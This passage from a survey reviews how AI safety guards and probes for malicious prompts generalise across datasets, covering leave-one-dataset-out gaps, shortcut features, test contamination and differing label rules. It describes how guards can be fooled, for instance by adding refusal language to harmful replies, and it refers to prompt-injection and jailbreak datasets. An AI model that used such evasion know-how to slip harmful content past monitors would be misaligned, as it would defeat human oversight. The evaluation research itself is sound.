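| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a malicious one in 0.4% of pairs under cross-validation and in 8.8% under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, 22 times as many. The probe still learned something that transfers, since its LODO AUC of 0.912 is far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Cross-validation also hides differences between the four models. They all score above 0.99 there, but under LODO the best and worst are nine points apart.

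The LODO figure pools the scores from 17 differently trained probes into one AUROC. If one probe tends to give higher scores than another, the pooled figure drops even when each probe ranks its own test items well. Pooling is hard to avoid, because a dataset with only one class has no AUROC of its own. But some probes also rank their own test items poorly. Across the six datasets with both classes, the LODO AUROC ranges from 0.655 to 0.994.

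Six of the datasets come with an official test split, so Fomin could also compare accuracy dataset by dataset.

| Dataset | Gap (points) | Accuracy with the dataset left out | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Official test split: items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 25.4 | 69.1% | 94.5% | 10,000 |
| Mosscap | 20.1 | 79.4% | 99.5% | 27,728 |
| Qualifire | 18.0 | 77.8% | 95.8% | 5,000 |
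| Enron | 16.6 | 82.6% | 99.2% | 4,000 |
| deepset | 2.5 | 77.7% | 80.2% | 116 |
| SafeGuard | 1.2 | 96.7% | 97.9% | 2,060 |

The two accuracy columns use different test items. The in-training column uses the official test split, and the left-out column uses Fomin's capped pool (10,114 items for Mosscap and 10,000 for Enron). The gaps can therefore partly reflect differences in test difficulty, and small gaps mean little. The deepset test has only 116 items, so its standard error is about 3.7 points, which is larger than its gap. The four gaps above 16 points are too large for noise of that size to explain. SafeGuard is a real exception, since a probe trained without that dataset does almost as well on it as one trained with it.

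Every item in the Enron row is harmless, so accuracy of 82.6% means that the probe flagged 17.4% of ordinary business emails. When Enron is left out of training, the remaining datasets with many emails are almost entirely malicious. The probe may have learned to associate email formatting with malice, although Fomin doesn't test that directly.

Results on the left-out datasets also vary in ways that would be hard to predict and that cross-validation alone would not reveal. The Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench, even though both are lists of harmful requests. Reading the activations at a later token raised the detection rate on HarmBench to 65.0% but lowered it on another dataset, LLMail, from 71.4% to 29.1%. The detection rate on InjecAgent, a set of instructions planted in the output of software tools, was 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and 0% with Qwen-3.5-2B.

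Fomin also ran some released detectors without retraining them. At a false-positive rate of 3.0% on harmless prompts, Llama Guard 3 caught 97.4% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench. The probe, with each dataset left out in turn and its threshold set to give the same false-positive rate, caught 63.9%. Llama Guard 3 did worse than the probe on attempts to manipulate the chatbot, which it wasn't designed to detect. The size of a probe's LODO gap therefore shouldn't be applied to a released guard. A guard has much more varied training data, and Meta may have trained Llama Guard 3 on requests like these.

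### Recognising the dataset instead of the harm

Fomin suspects that scores fall because some datasets contain only one class. If every Enron item is harmless and every AdvBench item is malicious, a classifier can label both datasets correctly by recognizing which one an item came from, without learning what makes a request harmful. This works in cross-validation, where the test items come from the same datasets as the training items, but not under LODO, where the classifier has never seen the test dataset.

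This would explain the gap only if the datasets are easy to tell apart, the classifier relies on the differences, and removing that reliance shrinks the gap.

Fomin trained a second classifier to identify each text's source dataset from sparse-autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder converts a model's activations into a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text, which researchers hope are individually interpretable. The one for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features. The dataset classifier was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 datasets. With raw activations instead, it was right 89.1% of the time. The explanation requires that the datasets be distinguishable, but this is far from enough to establish it, since any collections on different subjects are easy to tell apart.

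To find out whether the malicious-prompt probe relies on dataset differences, Fomin measured how much each feature's weight depends on a single dataset. Let w_j be the weight of feature j when the probe trains on everything, and w_j^(−i) its weight when dataset i is left out. The feature's retention is

r_j = min_i ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 when all the datasets are in training. Its weight is 1.9 without dataset A, 2.2 without B, and 0.3 without C. The ratios to the original weight are 0.95, 1.10 and 0.15, and the retention is the smallest of these, 0.15. Most of the feature's weight came from dataset C. If another feature with a weight of 2.0 went to 1.8, 2.1 and 1.7, its retention would be 0.85, so no single dataset matters much to it. If leaving out a dataset flips the sign of a weight, the ratio is negative, which means the original weight had the wrong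 sign for the remaining datasets.

Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama-3.1-8B probe, 28% were shortcuts. For Gemma-3-27B, the share was 44%. These shares depend a lot on the cutoff. For Llama, the share is 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

Eight of the 14 shortcuts fire about as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so they look like markers of a dataset, such as its formatting. The other six fire much more often on malicious prompts, and a researcher checking features one by one would probably have taken them for real signs of malice. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left out the jayavibhav dataset.

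Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is spurious, though. Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, accounts for six of the 14 shortcuts and supplies nearly all the extraction attempts in the benchmark. Without Mosscap, even a feature that correctly detects such attempts would lose most of its weight, because the training data would contain almost no other examples of them. Retention therefore can't distinguish a feature that detects Mosscap's formatting from one that detects password theft. Also, when several features carry similar information, a small change in the data can make logistic regression shift weight from one to another, and taking the minimum over 18 datasets picks out the largest such shift.

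When Fomin repeated the comparison on five datasets that mix harmful and harmless items, he still found a weighted accuracy gap of 12.5 points. He left out the sixth mixed dataset because 95% of its items are malicious. Knowing which of the five an item came from doesn't settle its label, so a classifier that simply recognizes the dataset and looks up its label doesn't explain the gap. The source can still help, since the harmful and harmless items may differ in ways specific to that collection, as the SNLI sentences did.

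### Testing the explanation

If the 14 shortcut features caused the gap, removing them should raise AUROC, but it fell by 0.1 point. Fomin describes this as the pooled AUROC in his main text, but as the average over the mixed datasets in his appendix, where it falls from 0.867 to 0.866. The conclusion is the same either way. Individual datasets changed more: deepset gained 2.8 points and jayavibhav lost 2.4. Fomin thinks other features make up for the missing ones and writes, "we therefore do not claim shortcuts cause the gap."

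The experiment doesn't rule out shortcuts, because Fomin searched only the 50 most heavily weighted of 131,072 features, and the information that identifies a dataset is probably spread over many more. He also tried seven standard remedies for classifiers that fail on new sources. Most aim to make the classifier ignore the source or to stop large datasets from dominating.

| Remedy | What it does | Change in LODO accuracy (points) |
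|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Trains the representation so that a second network can't identify the dataset | +0.4, unstable between runs |
| Subspace projection | Deletes the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Inverse-frequency weighting | Gives items from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| Inverse-square-root weighting | Does the same more gently | −0.5 |
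| Category weighting | Balances the kinds of attack instead of the datasets | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Balances malicious and harmless items | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Deleting shortcut features (Gemma-3-27B) | Sets the 22 identified shortcuts to zero | +0.7 |

The best result is a gain of 0.7 points in accuracy, on a model whose gap is 8.0 points in AUROC. The two measures aren't on the same scale, but no method in the table comes close to closing the gap. Fomin says he didn't tune these methods exhaustively. Zhang and colleagues got a similar result in language inference. They tried five methods for removing the SNLI cues from a simple network, and the best raised its average accuracy on the other datasets from 49.4% to 52.7%, while its accuracy on SNLI fell from 79.6% to 71.3%.

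Of the methods that failed, subspace projection is the most informative. Deleting the 16 directions that identify the dataset lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02. If those features were separate from the signs of malice, deleting them should have helped or done nothing. Scores on single datasets changed much more, with LLMail up 21.4 points and InjecAgent down 34.4. Fomin also found that 9.2% of the probe's weight lies in those 16 directions, against 0.4% for random ones. So some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps to identify malice. That makes sense if each dataset contains its own kind of attack, because the kind of attack then nearly identifies the dataset. Fomin treats the overlap as suggestive, not as proof of a cause.

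Missing coverage remains a serious alternative explanation. The probe may do badly on a left-out dataset because it has never seen that sort of prompt, rather than because it learned something false. Fomin provides some evidence on this by also leaving out whole categories. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1%, with either AdvBench or HarmBench still in training, to 44.6% with both gone, so the probe had been using one to handle the other. Accuracy barely changed for the two jailbreak datasets, which hold attempts to get past a chatbot's safety training (70.8% to 69.8%), or for the three sets of planted instructions (62.3% to 61.6%). Having related datasets in training hardly helped in these categories, which suggests that datasets with the same category name can have very little in common.

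Differing label rules are another possible explanation for the drop, because two teams may disagree on whether the same prompt is malicious. Fomin also found that some harmless prompts appear in more than one collection, so a few of the "unseen" items are in the training data, and the true gap may be slightly larger than he reports.

The evidence for the size of the drop is stronger than the evidence for its cause. Fomin's gap appears with all four language models he compared, and it is in line with what hate-speech researchers found with quite different classifiers. Shortcuts, missing coverage and label differences would all produce such a gap, and his experiments don't show how much each contributes.

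### Transfer in two other detectors

Two other 2026 papers tested small detectors across datasets, and they use some of the same public collections as guard developers do.

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) audited tools that check text against written rules, such as privacy law or a platform's policy. Their detector is even simpler than Fomin's probe. It averages a language model's activations over a small number of acceptable texts, does the same for violating texts, and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction. A new text's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. They tested the detector on eleven datasets. Four concern regulation or professional rules, and seven are safety datasets, including ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails and both versions of Aegis.

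The average AUROC was 0.849 when the direction came from the same dataset as the test and 0.728 when it came from the other ten, a drop of 0.12. Random directions, with the layer chosen by the same procedure, gave 0.557. Scores fell from 0.864 to 0.718 on WildGuardMix and from 0.780 to 0.694 on Aegis 2.0, but rose slightly on BeaverTails, from 0.810 to 0.820.

Sadhu and colleagues ran the same test on a bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and ignores their order. It also averaged 0.728, so vocabulary may account for most of what carries over between datasets, at least for detectors of this kind. Bag-of-words classifiers do much better when they are trained and tested on different parts of the same dataset. On ToxicChat, the strongest one scored 0.903 with cross-validation, while the one trained on the other ten datasets scored 0.674. The second model had far less training data, so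 the change of source doesn't explain the whole difference.

Scores collapsed when a whole family of datasets was left out of training. A direction built only from the four compliance datasets averaged an AUROC of 0.552 on the seven safety datasets. One built only from the safety datasets averaged 0.476 on the compliance datasets, slightly worse than guessing. The detector still scored 0.784 on one compliance dataset, but it scored about 0.3 on two others, on finance and law, where it mostly ranked acceptable texts as worse than violating ones.

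The family test is an extreme case because the meaning of the label changes between families, so it is weaker evidence of inflated scores than it appears. A detector trained to tell whether a text breaks a financial rule can't necessarily tell whether a text is toxic, or the reverse. The drop of 0.12 from leaving out one dataset is closer to the drop to expect when a guard is used on another team's safety data.

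*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) presents HERALD, a detector that measures how strongly a prompt's representation points in a "harmful" direction at each layer of a language model. A very small classifier then uses the shape of that curve to decide whether the prompt is harmful. The main results come from training on WildGuardMix. As a harder test, Mohammad and Bayazıt trained on Aegis alone or HarmBench alone, presumably adding safe prompts from elsewhere to HarmBench because it has none. They summarise the drop as 4 to 8 F1 points, but their tables show a wider range across the three language models they used.

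| Training data | Test data | F1 | F1 when trained on WildGuardMix | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | HarmBench | 84.9–88.6 | 97.4–97.9 | 8.8–12.7 |
| Aegis | XSTest | 83.8–87.3 | 93.7–95.8 | 8.5–10.8 |
| HarmBench | Aegis | 79.9–85.2 | 84.1–88.7 | 3.5–5.3 |
| HarmBench | WildGuardMix | 80.1–85.9 | 86.3–87.9 | 2.0–6.2 |

Only the last row of the fourth column contains in-distribution scores, although Mohammad and Bayazıt use that label for the whole column. The other three rows compare two detectors that were both trained on something other than the test collection. They show that WildGuardMix is a better training set than Aegis or HarmBench for this purpose, perhaps because it is larger and more varied. In the last row, which does measure the benefit of training on the test's own collection, the loss is 2.0 to 6.2 points. That is small compared with Fomin's figures, though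 F1 and AUROC can't be converted into each other.

WildGuardMix shares a source with WildJailbreak, one of the test sets, so a second check in the same paper tested whether HERALD had an advantage there. HERALD's best score fell 2.7 points, from 98.4 to 95.7, on the 412 WildJailbreak prompts that least resembled WildGuardMix. ShieldGemma also lost 2.7 points on these prompts and Llama Guard 3 lost 1.6, although according to the paper neither guard's training data overlapped with WildGuardMix. Most of HERALD's loss therefore came from the selected prompts being harder for all three models, but without the other two for comparison it would have looked like evidence of inflation.

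### Released guards that react to surface cues

Nobody in these studies retrained a full-size guard with one dataset left out. Researchers instead tested whether released guards rely on surface cues by changing the test data and checking how the verdicts changed. This method can show whether a particular guard relies on a particular cue, but it can't measure the total size of the score gap.

In an early example, Liu and colleagues gave guards the single word "unsafe" as input, and many confidently predicted "unsafe". When they asked guards of the Llama Guard family to judge a blank reply, the verdict depended heavily on the user's prompt.

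Later tests use harmless prompts that contain trigger words, which are words typical of attempts to manipulate a chatbot. One such set, NotInject, has 113 prompts with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. Since every prompt is harmless, every flag is an error. In *Safety Reconstructed*, a 2026 paper on a new guard, the Granite guard's false-positive rate rose from 1.77% with one trigger word to 10.62% with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.54% and Llama Guard 4's from 0% to 2.65%. ShieldGemma flagged none of the prompts. The counts are small (10.62% is 12 prompts and 3.54% is four), so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size. Showing that trigger words cause the errors also requires the error rate on ordinary harmless prompts. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) includes that comparison by using 3,978 ordinary prompts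 alongside the three-word ones.

The refusal cue in WildGuardMix is larger, and researchers can trace it to the training data. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that 10,651 of the dataset's 21,286 replies to harmful prompts are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". A guard trained on this data can learn to treat refusal language as a sign that a reply is safe. That is usually true, but the label is supposed to show whether the reply is harmful, and a reply can contain both a refusal and harmful content.

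Feng and colleagues added refusal language to the 282 harmful replies in WildGuardTest and left the harmful content as it was, so the correct verdict didn't change. They used three versions of the refusal and counted a reply as lost if the guard caught the original but missed at least one of the altered versions. As a control, they did the same with three sentences that weren't refusals.

| Guard | Trained on | Harmful replies caught, unaltered | Lost after adding a refusal | Lost after adding a control sentence |
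|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | WildGuardMix | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | Aegis 2.0 | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Data derived from Aegis 2.0 | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

All the percentages are shares of the 282 replies, so WildGuard missed more than half of the harmful replies it had caught before. GR-Train has nearly the same imbalance as WildGuardMix, with only 114 harmful replies among 19,750 refusals. The two Nemotron guards reacted only slightly more to the refusals than to the control sentences. NVIDIA had added 5,200 synthetic safe replies to Aegis 2.0, many of which explain the danger or offer other help instead of simply refusing. Feng and colleagues think this variety protected the guards. The comparison is consistent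 with an effect of the training data but doesn't isolate it, because the guards also differ in their underlying models. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard also reacted to refusal language, but their developers haven't disclosed enough about the training data for anyone to check for the same imbalance.

An ordinary test from the same pipeline is unlikely to expose this cue. In such data a reply that contains a refusal is nearly always harmless, so relying on the cue raises a guard's score. Feng and colleagues located a small set of internal components associated with the cue in seven guards and suppressed them without retraining. The average share of lost replies on WildGuardTest fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while performance on the unaltered test stayed about the same. A guard can therefore get nearly the same benchmark score with the shortcut as it does largely without it. It is unclear how often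 the difference matters in use, since harmful replies that contain a refusal are rare in the data Feng and colleagues audited.

Training data can also accidentally teach a guard a new cue. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), a guard fine-tuned on indirectly worded requests that were all labelled unsafe began to treat indirect wording itself as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests with similar wording corrected this.

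## Test items that also appear in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test items, or near copies of them, in a guard's training data. It is a different problem from in-distribution testing. WildGuardTest comes from the same pipeline as WildGuard's training data, but the WildGuard team kept its items out of training, so the prompts should be new to WildGuard. On a contaminated test, the guard may already have learned the label of the exact text it is classifying. This can happen even when a different team built the test, because developers gather training data from many public sources and most benchmarks are public.

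### A benchmark in the training pool

The clearest published case involves two small guards for Polish text. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) presents Sójka, which was trained on 6,885 texts that more than 1,500 volunteers rated for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Sójka has versions with 124 million and 443 million parameters. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) describes a rival guard, also called Baszta, from the company Billennium. It is the same size as the smaller Sójka and uses the same five categories. Its training pool of 26,248 texts combines Sójka's data with other public Polish datasets and 1,294 synthetic prompts.

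PL-Guard was a natural outside test for Baszta. In *PL-Guard*, Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) checked the labels of more than 7,000 Polish prompts and chatbot replies by hand. They took 900 items for a test set, 50 for each of 14 kinds of harm plus 200 safe ones, and kept 6,487 for training. They also made a second test set, PL-Guard-adv, by adding typos and other character errors to the same 900 items.

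On PL-Guard, Baszta reached an unsafe-class F1 of 0.997 with a false-positive rate of 1.0%, which works out to about four mistakes in 900 items and a macro-F1 of about 0.99. Krasnodębska and colleagues had started from the same base model, HerBERT, and their best guard reached a macro-F1 of 0.935. That guard fell to 0.879 on the misspelled copy of PL-Guard, while Baszta's score did not drop.

Górski and colleagues then found 899 of the 900 test items in Baszta's training pool, along with 765 of the 900 misspelled ones. They attributed the scores to memorisation and left both sets out of their held-out results. Both sets had entered the pool as ordinary training sources. Krasnodębska and colleagues announced the release of the test sets but not the training items, so the test sets were presumably the only PL-Guard data other teams could download.

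Sójka has a similar problem. Wróbel and colleagues first trained a version on 2,295 texts and tested it on the other 4,590, then trained the version meant for deployment on 6,285 of the 6,885 texts. At least 3,990 of the 4,590 test texts must therefore be in the deployed version's training data. The published scores on this test set are sound because they come from the earlier version, but anyone who runs the deployed version on it will probably get an inflated score.

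### Matching whole texts

Górski and colleagues looked for contamination with exact matching, the simplest method. They converted every text to lower case, collapsed the whitespace and searched the training pool for identical strings.

| Benchmark | Items | Found in Baszta's training pool | What the team did |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL-Guard | 900 | 899 | Excluded the benchmark |
| PL-Guard-adv (with typos) | 900 | 765 | Excluded the benchmark |
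| KLEJ CBD (cyberbullying) | 1,000 | 149 | Removed the 149 |
| BAN-PL (social media posts) | 24,000 | 461 | Removed the 461 |
| HateCheck-PL (hate speech) | 3,815 | 0 | Kept all |
| PolyGuardPrompts-PL (chatbot prompts) | 1,725 | 0 | Kept all |
| Gadzi Język (harmful prompts) | 520 | 0 | Kept all |

Exact matching takes little compute and rarely raises a false alarm, but it misses copies that differ by even one character. In the PL-Guard-adv row, the search didn't find 135 of the misspelled items. Each of these is a misspelled copy of a PL-Guard item, and all but one of the PL-Guard items were in the pool, so nearly the whole PL-Guard-adv set was in effect contaminated.

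A test set with no exact matches in the training data may still not be independent of it, as Górski and colleagues point out about their own check. The KLEJ CBD items come from PolEval, a corpus that also supplied training data, so near duplicates may remain among the 851 items they kept.

Gadzi Język has no exact matches in Baszta's training data, but the team wrote Baszta's synthetic training prompts to imitate its style and chose the final model by its score on that benchmark. When they removed all the synthetic data from the training of a closely related version of the guard, its macro-F1 on Gadzi Język fell from 0.633 to 0.472. Learning a benchmark's style isn't contamination in the strict sense, but it makes Gadzi Język an easier test for Baszta than for a guard whose developers had never looked at it.

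### Matching parts of a text

A more sensitive method compares short runs of words. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. Let S(t) be the set of three-word sequences in a test item t, and S(d) the same set for a training text d. The containment of t in d is

C(t, d) = |S(t) ∩ S(d)| / |S(t)|

For example, the test prompt "how do I keep bees in a small garden" has seven three-word sequences. The training text "please explain how do I keep bees in winter" contains four of them, so the containment is 4/7, or 0.57. An auditor who flags everything above 0.5 would count the pair as an overlap, but one who sets the limit at 0.7 would not. A paraphrase such as "what's the best way to look after a hive on a small plot" has a containment of 0, so no limit would flag it.

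The length of the sequence also matters, because short sequences turn up in unrelated texts and long ones survive only in near-verbatim copies. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the training data of its guard for AI agents with two test benchmarks, at lengths from one word to 13. The overlap was 0% at ten words and at 13. However, GPT-5.4 had rewritten the training tasks, and a rewritten copy seldom keeps ten words in a row, so this check would not have found reworded copies. Copies were unlikely anyway, because the tasks came from benchmarks other than the two used for testing. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), on a guard for text and images, combines exact matching with a search for shared runs of 13 tokens and for identical images. The exact searches found no copies on nine benchmarks, including XSTest and HarmBench.

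Oblakov and colleagues published a more thorough audit of HiveTraceGuard-Pro, using three-word sequences to compare each test item with 736,803 texts in the training corpus. They first checked the scan by planting test items in the corpus. These had a containment of 1.0, and copies with a fifth of the text cut off still scored at least 0.7.

The audit found overlap with four benchmarks:

- 21.3% of the Aegis 2.0 test prompts, including 176 substantive word-for-word copies among 1,964 prompts.
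- At least 27.1% of the team's Russian prompt-injection set, which holds 4,417 attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. The public repository behind this set was also a training source.
- 10.0% of the attacks in S-Eval, all in one category. That category uses publicly available templates, and the same templates appear word for word in the training corpus.
- 3.2% of ToxicChat.

The Aegis 2.0 figure is surprising because the team had tried to keep those prompts out. The assembly stage that supplied most of the corpus removed a text only if it matched a whole test message of at least 40 characters, which would let short prompts and near copies through. Stricter rules had removed too much data. An early one, based on four-character sequences, removed 92–96% of the candidate data. A later one removed too many harmless Russian prompts that the team had paired with harmful prompts on the same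 subjects to teach the guard to tell them apart.

HiveTraceLab lists Anthropic's public harmlessness data among its sources, and both Aegis datasets draw on material that Anthropic published. The same prompt can therefore reach both the training corpus and the Aegis 2.0 test set, even if nobody copied the test file.

### Rescoring without the overlap

Once an auditor has a list of overlapping items, the easiest next step is to delete them from the test and recompute the score. Oblakov and colleagues did this for their own guard.

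| Test | Items removed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 prompts | The 199 exact matches | F1 0.8229 | F1 0.8230 |
| Aegis 2.0 prompts | Everything above the strictest cut, a containment of 50% (394 items) | F1 0.8229 | F1 0.809 |
| S-Eval attacks | The whole overlapping category | Recall 0.806 | Recall 0.784 |
| Russian prompt injection | Any of the cuts tried | Recall 0.999 | Changes by less than 0.001 |

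Other benchmarks changed by at most 0.017. Contaminated items therefore contributed little directly to these scores. For recall or accuracy, the arithmetic is simple. If a share c of the test is contaminated, the score is

A = (1 − c) × A_clean + c × A_seen

so the inflation, A − A_clean, is c × (A_seen − A_clean). On S-Eval, c is 0.10, the recall on the overlapping category is 0.996 and the recall on everything else is 0.784. The inflation is 0.10 × 0.212, or about 0.02. By the same formula, an overlap of 3.2% can't directly add more than about three points of accuracy. PL-Guard is at the other extreme. With c close to 1, Baszta has no clean items left to rescore.

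The unchanged Aegis score suggests that the guard hadn't memorised the copies. If it had learned the correct label for all 199 exact matches, and they had the same mix of harmful and safe prompts as the rest, removing them would have lowered the F1 to about 0.80 and raised the false-positive rate from about 16% to about 18%. Neither happened, so the guard made mistakes on prompts from its own training data about as often as on other prompts. One possible reason is that the copies have labels from their source datasets, which may differ from the labels in Aegis 2.0.

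A small change in score after removal doesn't show that the guard would have scored as well without training on the overlapping items. That training may help it with similar items that remain, so A_clean in the formula may be higher than the score, on the same items, of a guard that never saw the test. Removal also changes the mix of test items. Deleting the S-Eval category takes out an entire kind of attack, and the 0.996 recall there may mean only that the category is easy. Other guards' recall on that category would help show whether it is.

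Rescoring a guard after deleting test items can be uninformative, as with the Russian prompt-injection result. The guard missed four of 4,417 items, so recall stays near 0.999 whichever items the team deletes. Oblakov and colleagues warn against treating the 0.999 as an independent estimate of how well the guard generalises.

Rescoring also covers only the overlap that the scan found. The English and Russian prompt-injection sets contain the same items in different languages, but the scan found only 0.07% overlap for the English set because a search for shared words can't match a Russian sentence with its English version. Comparing recall on the two sets gives a rough check. HiveTraceGuard-Pro caught 88% of the English items and 99.9% of the Russian ones. Of the 14 other guards in the main comparison, only the smallest Qwen3Guard gained more from English to Russian, and five did worse in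 Russian. Contamination of the Russian set could explain HiveTraceGuard-Pro's gain, but so could the fact that it was built for Russian. The comparison also doesn't measure how much the Russian training items contributed to the English score.

### Embeddings and retraining

Embedding search can find copies that share no wording. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. For each test item, the auditor finds the training text with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. With a multilingual embedding model, the search can in principle pair a text with its translation. However, a high similarity may reflect a shared subject or format as easily as a copy, and no cutoff separates the two.

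*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a guard for AI agents, language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a file system. The guard judges whether a proposed tool call is safe. Its first training stage uses 3,000 examples, and the second adds 4,000.

The search found little sign of copying in the users' instructions. On every benchmark, at least 99.7% of the test instructions had a similarity below 0.90 to their nearest training instruction. As a baseline, the team also measured the average similarity between a first-stage training instruction and its nearest neighbour in the same set, which was 0.78. For test instructions, the average similarity to the nearest first-stage example ranged from 0.64 to 0.74, so on average they were less similar to the training data than the training examples were to each other.

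Tool descriptions were much closer. On the R-Judge benchmark, a quarter of the test items with tool descriptions had a first-stage match of 0.90 or higher. This could be leakage, or two email tools may just need similar descriptions.

Zheng and colleagues tested the difference by retraining, which is a stronger test than rescoring because it changes the guard and keeps the benchmark the same. They deleted every first-stage example with a tool whose description had a similarity above 0.90 to any benchmark tool, leaving 2,814 of the 3,000 examples. They then trained two guards from the same starting point with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data.

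| Benchmark | Test items with a tool match of 0.90 or higher | F1, full data | F1, filtered data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Bench-Dojo | 15.3% | 86.8 | 91.0 | +4.2 |
| TS-Bench-Harm | 9.4% | 78.2 | 74.6 | −3.6 |
| ATBench | 19.9% | 69.9 | 68.3 | −1.6 |
| R-Judge | 25.1% | 88.5 | 90.6 | +2.1 |
| Average | | 80.9 | 81.1 | +0.2 |

Average F1 barely changed after filtering. It rose on R-Judge, which has the most matches, and fell most on TS-Bench-Harm, which has the fewest. If the matching tools had inflated the scores, F1 should have fallen overall, and most where matches are most common. Overlapping tool descriptions are therefore unlikely to explain much of StepGuard's performance.

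The experiment can't rule out an effect of a few points, because each guard was trained only once and randomness in training can shift scores by that much even on identical data. A third guard, trained after deleting 186 random examples, would have shown how much of the change in scores is noise. The comparison also covers only the first training stage, and the filter removed only examples with closely matching tools.

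Retraining without the overlap is a narrower version of leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing. LODO removes a whole dataset, so the drop in score combines the effect of contamination with the advantage of training on similar data. Removing only the overlapping items isolates the effect of contamination, if the search found all of them. For Baszta, the two approaches would be almost the same, because removing the overlap would mean removing nearly the whole PL-Guard test.

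### Guards that nobody outside can audit

All of these methods need the training data. Oblakov and colleagues could adjust the scores of their own guard but not those of the 34 others, so the Aegis 2.0 scores of NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3 have a warning instead of a correction. Outsiders can't repeat the HiveTraceGuard-Pro audit because HiveTraceLab has released the guard's weights but not its training corpus.

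Górski and colleagues could check one rival guard, Sójka, for test items in its training data. Sójka's training texts are public and form part of Baszta's own pool, so a single audit covered both guards. They could not check Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard or HerBERT-PL-Guard, which Krasnodębska and colleagues released. This matters on PolyGuardPrompts-PL, where HerBERT-PL-Guard scored an F1 of 0.816 against Baszta's 0.562. Krasnodębska and colleagues trained on 135,497 items from the Polish part of the PolyGuard collection, so the test is probably in-distribution for their guard. Only they can check whether any test items were also among those 135,497.

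This biases comparisons against developers who check their training data for test items. A team that audits its own guard removes overlapping items, marks its scores with warnings or drops a benchmark, while the same table lists the scores of unaudited guards without any adjustment. Some evaluators instead try to infer contamination from a guard's behaviour. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), for instance, raises contamination as a possible reason why guards did worse on newly written prompts than on public ones, without an audit of any guard's training data. New prompts usually differ from a public benchmark in other ways too, so a lower score on them is weak evidence that a guard trained on the benchmark.

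## Datasets that label harm by different rules

Differing label rules lower a guard's score on other groups' datasets, and can do so even when the guard makes no mistakes by its own policy. This is separate from contamination and dataset-specific cues, which can raise its score on familiar data.

Take an invented prompt: "Write an angry email to my landlord, the useless bastard still hasn't fixed the damn heating."

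| Rule book | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists profanity as a harm, as Aegis does | Unsafe | The prompt contains swearing |
| Lists hate, violence, crime and similar harms, as Llama Guard's first policy does | Safe | The user wants a complaint letter |

A guard trained under the second rule book lets the prompt pass, which is correct by its own policy, but a test labelled under the first counts that as a missed harmful item. If the guard and the test swap rule books, the disagreement counts as a false alarm.

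Let P be the set of test items that the guard's policy treats as harmful, and Q the set that the test labels as harmful. A guard that applies its own policy perfectly then scores

F1 = 2|P ∩ Q| / (|P| + |Q|)

Suppose a test labels 400 items as harmful, but 80 of them are merely rude. A guard that follows its own policy and flags only the other 320 has an F1 of 640/720, or 0.89. It can score higher only by learning the test's rules and flagging rude items too.

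The benchmark of 14 guards by Harsh and colleagues shows the effect on real data. Most of their texts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text with toxicity scores from Google's Perspective service instead of safe and unsafe labels. They called a text unsafe if its score was above 0.5, then repeated the analysis with other cutoffs, which changed the labels but not the guards' verdicts.

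| Cutoff for "unsafe" | Share of benchmark labelled unsafe | Qwen guard, F1 | WildGuard, F1 | Granite Guardian, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 0.819 | 0.739 | 0.692 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 0.756 | 0.734 | 0.726 |
| 0.7 | 24% | 0.494 | 0.531 | 0.553 |

The Qwen guard ranks first of the 14 by F1 at a cutoff of 0.3 but tenth at 0.7. It stays first by recall, the measure Harsh and colleagues use when they describe the rankings as stable. Some of the fall in F1 comes from the smaller share of harmful items at the higher cutoff, which lowers precision for any guard that raises false alarms.

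### Adapting Llama Guard to other people's rules

Llama Guard takes its policy as part of the input, so an evaluator can replace Meta's harm categories with the test dataset's. Inan and colleagues did this for the outside scores quoted earlier, an AUPRC of 0.847 on OpenAI Moderation and 0.626 on ToxicChat. These results are "zero-shot", meaning that the prompt included a short description of the dataset's categories but no labelled examples.

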